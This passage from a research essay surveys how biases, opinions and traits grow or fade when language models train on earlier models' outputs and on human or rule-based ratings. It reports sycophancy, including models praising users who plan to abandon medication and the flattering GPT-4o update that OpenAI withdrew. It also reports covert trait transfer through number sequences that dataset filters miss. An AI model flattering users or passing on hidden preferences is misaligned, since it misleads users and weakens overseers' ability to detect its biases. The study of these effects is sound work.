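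The theory so far also assumes that people select what they honestly like. Wei and Zhang (2025) found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that hostile selectors can misdirect the process, and that adding real data is not always enough to prevent this.

### Which assumptions do real laboratories break?

Most of these results assume a fixed reward. But laboratories often retrain their reward models on new ratings of the current model's answers, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.) The new ratings are supposed to correct the reward model's mistakes.

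Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining a reward model on answers from the model it helps train can make the reward model's mistakes worse. During training, the model finds answers that the reward model overrates and produces more of them. These answers then fill the data for retraining the reward model, which can reinforce the error, especially if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The usual training method ignores the effect of the model's answers on this retraining. Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty that accounts for it, which led to better answers in a test with a language model of about one billion parameters.

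A changing reward therefore doesn't guarantee a weaker slant. It can leave the model with a taste that neither the developer nor the raters have. The developer's opinions would then be a poor guide to what the model says.

No laboratory achieves the perfect learning that the theory assumes, but this matters less for the main prediction. The image generators in the experiments also learned imperfectly, and selected traits still took over when there was no reference data. But those experiments tracked only ten classes of picture. A language model has far more traits, and selecting for one may change others that nobody is tracking.

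The assumption of many rounds also seems unrealistic, at least for successive releases. In the example with A and B, A reaches only 65% after three generations, and it would change less if the developer pretrained each new model on a large body of human text. So the results about what happens in the limit are a poor forecast of the next few models.

But a single preference training run with a weak penalty has the same effect as many rounds of selection, by the equivalence that Ferbach and colleagues found. With β = 0.1, a selector who prefers A by 60 to 40 gets a model that produces A 98% of the time. One run of post-training may therefore be enough to build in a developer's taste, whether or not the developer intends it. The strength of a slant in practice then depends at least as much on the penalty and the reward model as on the number of generations.

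Most of the theory considers a single model, but laboratories also train on the outputs of other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's outputs. Using more human-selected data brings a single model closer to its users' taste, but with two models it can move a model further away. Selecting the first model's outputs changes what the second learns, and the second's outputs then become training data for the first.

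Their proofs assume that each model has a single best setting of its parameters. This is not true of large neural networks, but they report the same reversals in experiments that violate the assumption. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to networks of models, where one developer's taste can reach a competitor's model without anyone at the competitor choosing it.

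## Do biases and opinions grow from one generation to the next?

The theory of selection predicts that a bias will grow if outputs are selected by the same preferences in every round. Most experiments on language models don't test this, because they train each model on the previous model's outputs without selecting among them.

A lean can persist in such a chain without growing. Suppose every round starts from the same base model, which gives a certain slanted answer 20% of the time, and finetunes it on the previous model's outputs. A simple description of the result is

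next share = 20% + f × (current share − 20%)

where f is the fraction of the difference that training passes on. If the first finetuned model gives the slanted answer 60% of the time and f is 0.9, the share falls to 34% after ten rounds. If f is exactly 1, it stays at 60%. If f is 1.1, it reaches 100% within eight rounds. Growth therefore requires each new model to exaggerate its training data, while a model that copies them imperfectly makes the lean fade.

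### Why a model may exaggerate

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explained one way this happens. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of photos of female health workers are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which. A program that picks the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. If users post the photos with these labels and the developer retrains the program on them, the share of women labeled as nurses in the data rises. A program that instead draws labels at random, in the proportions it has learned, will call two-thirds of the women nurses and leave the share unchanged.

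They derived a limit from this. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias of its training data. If every round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the model's bias never differs from the human level by more than

((m + k) / m) × δ

however many rounds follow. With four machine labels for every human one, the limit is 5δ. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit at all.

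A small δ matters a great deal. In one test, Taori and Hashimoto used photos of activities such as cooking, in which people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled subjects as female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%. So 20 of the 27 percentage points of increase came from one ordinary round of training, before any feedback.

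They also finetuned GPT-2 on sentences from the web for 13 rounds, with the model writing 80% of the new sentence endings. When the model drew its words nearly at random, 14.5% of the outputs were toxic at both the start and the end of the experiment. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the toxic share had fallen to 11.5% by the end, but the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 2.5 to 5.7. That rise exceeded the theoretical limit, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to beam search because it doesn't reproduce the proportions in the training data.

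### Political slant in small models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested GPT-2 for political slant as it was repeatedly trained on its own political articles. Holistic AI, the company behind the study, reports in a summary also titled *Bias Amplification* that the model leaned further to the right with each round. The researchers' statistical simulations also showed bias growing without sampling error, so a lean can grow without the random losses that drive model collapse.

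It is less clear whether ordinary precautions stop the growth. Holistic AI writes that none of three remedies did, including preservation and accumulation, whose names suggest that they keep older data in the training set. But an abstract of the study reposted as *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?* reports that both worked. The repost appears to come from an earlier version, so the researchers may have changed their conclusion after further tests. I would not rely much on this experiment alone, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

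Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using newer models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They made five collections of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. In each of 20 generations, they finetuned a fresh base model. They trained the first on 8,000 human tweets and each later one on 4,000 tweets from a pool to which every model added its own. They used Llama 3.3, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, to rate the political lean of the output.

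Collections of tweets far to the left or right became more moderate, as neutral tweets gradually replaced the extreme ones. A moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. These results would fit a drift towards a single point somewhat left of centre. Llama alone rated the tweets, so that point also depends on what it rates as neutral.

Kovač and colleagues also asked which properties of human text make a chain deteriorate. They ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of similar texts from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. Chains trained on text with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and variety, while those trained on better-written text tended to lose less. Text covering a wider range of meanings also tended to limit the loss of quality. When they trained models on all three sites together, the properties of one site's text rarely affected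 what the model wrote for another, with only three of 21 statistically significant effects crossing between sites. They did not test political lean, but if it behaves the same way, it could grow in one part of a model's output and fade elsewhere.

GPT-2 moved right and the newer models mostly moved towards the centre or the left, even though nobody in either study chose outputs for their politics. A slant that grows over generations is therefore not in itself evidence that the developer wanted it.

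### Seven planted traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested many more traits, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers gave the models seven traits: mystical bliss, a superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, which here meant recommending reckless investments.

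To give a model a trait, Roe and colleagues finetuned it on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This model then answered everyday questions about topics like work and health, and its answers became the next model's training data. Each round started again from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the training data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

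Under this test, one high score in a late round is enough to count as a change, so noise could produce false alarms. But a steady rise from 50 to 64 would not count.

With supervised finetuning, the belief in luck grew when it was planted with 24 examples and each model wrote 30 or 40 answers. When it was planted with 26 examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth round. More data made the traits last longer but did not make them grow. The bliss trait stayed about level with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in other runs it lasted at least 20 rounds.

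Roe and colleagues then repeated several of the cases in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers used in training and sampling. When they started from the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170. The second figure makes growth look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, two more examples could change the first model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

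They also had models write free-form documents, to imitate how machine-written text enters pretraining data through the web. Across three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each model wrote 30 documents but not when it wrote 50. Real pretraining uses far more text, so this is only indirect evidence about the web.

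Preference training gave a very different result. In each round, Roe and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the previous model, bliss and the belief in luck grew reliably over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Growth almost disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. Only one combination of settings still produced any, and it stopped after the second round.

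The difference comes from where each round starts. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. In the continued runs, the reference was the previous round's model, so each round could move the model further in the same direction. If the rater's preferences stay fixed, the formula for preference training implies that ten complete runs with a penalty of β have the same effect as one run with a penalty of β/10. With restarts, these moves can't add up, although a single run with a weak penalty can still produce a strong bias.

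Roe and colleagues found no clear growth when one model kept training on its own documents without preference pairs, so continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself. The preference in those pairs was also artificial, because it always favoured the newer model. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users might stop liking a trait once it became extreme.

### Growth at the expense of coherence

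Most of the traits that grew under supervised finetuning also ruined the text. The model with the strongest belief in luck eventually wrote little except luck-related emojis, which GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the highest possible score. A model that expressed hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural protection, because a developer would notice such a model and not release it.

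The protection is weaker for preference training. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of those answers as coherent, though the sentences became very short by the fourth round. In the milder runs, the range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew, so these models were not just repeating one answer.

Sycophancy is a worrying exception even under supervised finetuning. The models that became more sycophantic fell into formulaic praise but still wrote fluently. When users asked about stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, the models praised their courage and never advised against the plan. A developer who checked only whether the text was readable could miss this.

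### Does bias appear before other damage?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that a gender bias grew under plain imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 short human biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so roughly half of the text was human. In the few-shot version, it saw three human biographies and wrote a complete new one.

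To measure bias, the researchers showed the model human biographies and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy for men and for women. They combined the 28 differences into a single gap using a root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight.

The table shows this gap in percentage points, followed by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Continued" means each round trained the previous model further, and "restarted" means each round began from the same starting model.

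| Round | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, restarted | Few-shot, restarted | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
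| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 | – |

The last column is the best evidence that machine-written text widened the gap, which rose in all four conditions with synthetic biographies but not with human ones. Some of the changes also followed existing stereotypes. In the seeded, continued condition, the model was at first 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and 43 points better by round five.

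However, the gaps for single professions varied widely between rounds. In the same condition, the gap for physicians was 5 points in round three, 44 in round four and 12 in round five, so changes of a few points in the overall gap may be noise. Two other tests of stereotyping gave conflicting results. One bias score doubled over the five rounds, while the share of cases in which the model favoured a stereotyped sentence fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

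Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round fits this, because the gap rose while the MMLU score barely changed in the seeded conditions. But in the seeded, continued condition, the gap rose most in round four, after the MMLU score had already fallen by more than six points. They also point out that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that machine-written biographies are easy to predict.

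The MMLU score is not a good indicator of collapse here either. It fell to 34.6 with human text alone, almost as far as in the seeded, continued condition, where it fell to 33.8. Most of that loss probably came from repeatedly training a small model only on biographies. The few-shot, restarted condition supports the paper's claim better, because the gap reached 19.7 while the MMLU score fell by less than three points and the model got slightly better at naming professions.

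In the few-shot, continued condition, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model had deteriorated overall, so the smaller gap was not a recovery. Its MMLU score was about what guessing among four answers would give, and its accuracy in naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses makes the same mistakes for men and women, so general damage can shrink the gap.

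### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass a trait to the next model through unrelated text, even text that contains only sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a preference for owls in their experiments on subliminal learning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested when the effect occurs.

A simple model shows how this is possible if teacher and student start out identical. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and Δ is the change in the weights that gave the teacher its preference. Training the student on the teacher's output for some input x changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of

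(Δ · x) x

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to (Δ · x)², which can't be negative. So whatever x is about, the student either moves towards the teacher's preference or doesn't move along that direction. Large neural networks behave roughly like this when the changes are small. The argument fails if the two models started from different random parameters, because they store what they have learned in different arrangements.

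Tang and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without a shared start, although sharing one helps greatly. The original experiments had suggested that it was necessary. The team used Pythia, a family of small open models, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median increase among those students.

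| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

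Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that matched these frequencies but had no other pattern. The sequences produced 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models. Apparently, a preference can change how often a model uses each number, and a student that copies those frequencies acquires some of the preference.

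They also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than the number sequences did. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training, so this result may matter more in practice than the results with numbers.

Filtering a dataset for explicit mentions of a bias is therefore not enough to remove it. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) describe earlier work in which none of the defences tested on the data reliably removed or detected such a bias. In their own method, they compare suspect answers with clean ones and look for a topic that explains the difference. The method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model had written the data, but only 0.46 when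 they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These experiments show that preferences can pass from teacher to student, but not that they grow. They cover only one step, and a preference that reaches the student weaker than it was in the teacher would fade over a long chain. A student can occasionally end up more biased than its teacher, however. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that many students relied more than their teachers on misleading patterns in the data. Those teachers had been trained to rely less on such patterns, so distillation may have undone a correction instead of strengthening a bias. Distillation preserved the correction best when teacher and student were similar in size.

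### Why the experiments disagree

Roe and colleagues found little growth under imitation, and Proskurina and colleagues found growth in every synthetic condition, but the two studies set very different standards for what counts as growth. The largest rise in the gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues found was 7.2 points. The scales are not directly comparable, but a rise of that size in one of Roe's trait scores would have counted as no change. Both papers are therefore compatible with small leanings that grow by a few points.

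The traits also had different origins. The original models hardly ever wrote about spirals and flames or advised people to follow a golden thread, so every restart pulled the planted traits back towards zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, already had a gender gap of 10.3 points before it was trained on any of the experiment's biographies. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, which compares chains of models with the evolution of human culture, offers a theory that fits this difference. According to Roe and colleagues' summary, repeated training amplifies the biases a model already has. On this account, a loop strengthens a model's existing tendencies and gradually removes those introduced from outside, which would also explain why Kovač's chains seemed to drift towards one point.

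I find this the most plausible explanation, but one of Roe's results doesn't fit it. The original models showed almost no hopelessness, yet it grew again in 20 of 30 repeats from the same first model. It did so far more often than sycophancy, which the original models already showed to some degree.

Model size explains less than one might expect. Growth under imitation was clearest in GPT-2 and a model with half a billion parameters, and small models probably copy their data less exactly. But Kovač's models were not much larger, and they mostly became more moderate. Roe's document runs included a model with one billion parameters and still produced few cases of growth.

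Whether training restarts or continues matters mainly when someone is also selecting. Without selection, continuing made the gender gap larger by round four in the seeded version but smaller in the few-shot version, and it made no clear difference to Roe's traits. Growth was reliable and the text stayed readable only when training continued and selection followed a consistent preference.

These findings only partly support Navaroli's prediction that AI systems will double down on their own biases. A model's existing biases may well grow somewhat when it trains on unselected text, especially if little human text is added, but most planted opinions faded or stayed level. The risk is greater when developers repeatedly update the same model on feedback that favours the same traits. Roe and colleagues advise developers to limit consecutive rounds of DPO and to watch for traits that raters tend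 to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

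## How do human ratings and written rules shape what a model says?

Roe's DPO experiments used an artificial preference, so they don't show which traits real raters reward. Researchers have looked for evidence that raters favour flattery, conventional wording and particular political views. Developers also use models to do some of the rating by applying written rules, which moves the choice of values from the raters to the people who write the rules.

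### From comparisons to a finished model

After raters compare a model's answers, the developer trains a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one the raters chose, according to the Bradley–Terry rule. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Without a limit, the last step would push the model towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, including text that it overrates. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

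average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where both averages are over the new model's answers. Suppose training moves a little more probability from answer B to answer A. The reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises in proportion to β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A over B have already grown. At the best point the two are equal, so the odds have grown by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). For all answers together, this gives

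new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters choose A 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry rule. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, how often the trained model gives A depends on the penalty for departing from the starting model.

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
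| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model gives A exactly as often as raters choose it. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates their preference. Real training, including DPO, only approaches this solution.

A response's probability after training also depends on its probability before. Ratings can only reweight what the starting model might already say, so the trained model's output always reflects both the raters' preferences and the earlier training data.

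### Do raters prefer flattery?

The best-known evidence against the raters is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Five assistants of the time praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and sometimes gave up correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged this way.

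To see whether raters had encouraged this, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then used the labels to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Optimising for the reward model used to train Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. The language model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so they thought earlier training had probably contributed.

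Users are often right, so counting agreement does not show whether it was deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, therefore had a model grade whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

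For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, however, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when asked which answer they prefer than when the task draws their attention to values. If so, a developer's choice of raters and instructions partly determines which answers the raters prefer.

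They call the overall preference for agreement weak, but training can strengthen a weak preference. With ties excluded, the odds in the Anthropic data are 1.43 to 1 in favour of the more agreeable answer. If the two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, a model that started out equally likely to give either would, after training, give the agreeable one 67% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the actual effect is probably much smaller.

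In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. In separate tests, they counted how often a model dropped a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected, how often it sided with a user who had stated an opinion, and how often it gave flattering or evasive personal advice. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

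| Test and model | After pretraining | After supervised finetuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropping correct answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping correct answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Echoing opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
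| Echoing opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after supervised finetuning came in a stage after preference training, when OLMo 3's echoing of opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. That stage rewarded answers that a program could verify, so raters can't have caused the rise directly.

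Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with siding with the user, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were supervised finetuning datasets. They conclude that developers' choice of data is more to blame than raters' preferences, though they acknowledge that these measurements can't prove causation.

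Human raters may still be partly responsible, because the example answers used in finetuning often come from other assistants, as nearly all of SmolLM3's did. Developers had already trained those assistants to give answers that people like. If the assistants flattered users, SmolLM3 could have learned flattery by imitating them before anyone rated its own answers. Measuring when sycophancy enters a model therefore doesn't identify whose preferences it originally came from.

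Some flattery requires no further training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

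OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

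Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal used for the new reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will do well on that measure whatever its faults, and none of the tests OpenAI required for release checked specifically for sycophancy.

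This is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in particular were the cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of each change's effect on sycophancy.

### Why assistants tell the same joke

An assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and attributes much of the repetition to the people whose ratings are used to train the model. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will reward the answer that the model was already most likely to give.

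To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, from a dataset called HelpSteer. They then measured how probable two large base models (models with pretraining only) found each answer. The raters tended to give higher marks for helpfulness to the more probable one. If α is the strength of this typicality bias, the solution for preference training becomes

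new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the starting model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the more common joke's share rises to 69%. If α stays at 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92%. The other joke's share then falls from 40% to 8%, even though the raters have no preference for either joke's content.

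The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. They can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers measured the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Also, when two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one may be clearer, so part of the "bias" may be a reasonable judgment.

The training seems to hide variety more than destroy it. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. But people who want a joke from an assistant rarely ask this way, so most of what they publish, and what later models may train on, still comes from the narrower range.

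Other work also suggests that preference training reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised finetuning can make outputs more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised finetuning preserved variety and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA each got answers that all had the same meaning. TruthfulQA consists of factual questions, so some of this convergence may be an improvement.

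The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories that the developer of one open model had included in its post-training data. At least in that model, the habit came from those stories, whereas the PieFed commenter who bet on the name Elias blamed reinforcement learning.

### Whose opinions does a reward model favour?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. They found that base models leaned further right and that finetuning moved them left. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, although Americans were divided about him.

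In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested the reward models to find where the shift came from. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing the few examples with political content. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, though on taxes they favoured the right-leaning ones. The researchers found that differences in wording mostly couldn't explain the left lean, so its cause remained unknown. An American conservative might suspect the datasets, while a liberal might reply that the left-leaning statements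 were more often true. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and its result also depends on how well GPT-3.5 wrote each side's statements.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) converted the scores of seven open reward models into shares of support for each answer to 493 poll questions, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, which is hard to reconcile with a simple lean to the left. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. Adding instructions to the prompt did not correct the biases.

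Fulay and Elle both tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant reward model, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The polls covered much more than party politics. Elle's method may also favour groups whose members disagree. If a reward model scores all the answers to a question about equally, its shares come out nearly even, closer to those of a divided group than a united one.

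Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its scores can reflect that model's values as well as the raters' judgments. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models do keep some of these values. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

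Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before any preference training. They then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. They needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. In another team's pair, trained by a somewhat different method, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

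The pretraining data thus influence the result twice, through the old probabilities in the formula and through the reward. A critic who finds a lean in the finished model can't assume that the raters or the developer put it there. But the developer chooses the base model and could test for such differences first.

### Replacing raters with written rules

Anthropic introduced the best-known method of training by written rules in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave a model already trained to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They then had it criticise and rewrite each answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen, usually several times with different principles. Finally, they finetuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

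Next, this model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judged which answer in each pair better satisfied a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and on human ratings of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Claude 2's reward model also combined human judgments of helpfulness with a model's judgments of harmlessness, according to Sharma and colleagues.

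Apart from the prompts, the only new human contribution to the judgments of harm was a list of principles, which the researchers chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The model applied the list to more than 180,000 prompts, so changing one sentence of such a list can alter far more judgments than any single rater makes. With too much training, the model also answered many harmful requests with stock phrases that nobody had written into the principles, telling users that they were valid, valued and cared for.

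In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude that explains the reasons behind it. On political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or civil servant, giving balanced information on contested matters and generally not volunteering its own opinion, but stating the facts plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic openly says that Claude uses the document to write training data and rank possible answers, which means that a model writes and selects its successors' data by rules the company wrote.

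OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It tells the assistant not to pursue an agenda of its own and not to be sycophantic. OpenAI says agreement with the Model Spec is one thing it considers when designing rewards. In late 2024, it also described a method called deliberative alignment. A model reasons about a request with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and a second model grades the results by the same rules. OpenAI then trains on the best results with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the rules from memory.

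### Is it better to write the values down?

Defenders say that a developer can't avoid choosing values and should therefore state them. Bai and colleagues argued that every general AI system has some principles behind it, even if they stay hidden. Outsiders can read a constitution, quote it and complain when a model breaks it, which they can't do with the preferences of thousands of anonymous raters. Written rules also spare people from reading large amounts of disturbing text. Anyone who suspects a company of propaganda can check what it told the model to do on disputed questions. Those instructions are more evidence of intent than most critics of Grok had, though they don't prove the company is sincere.

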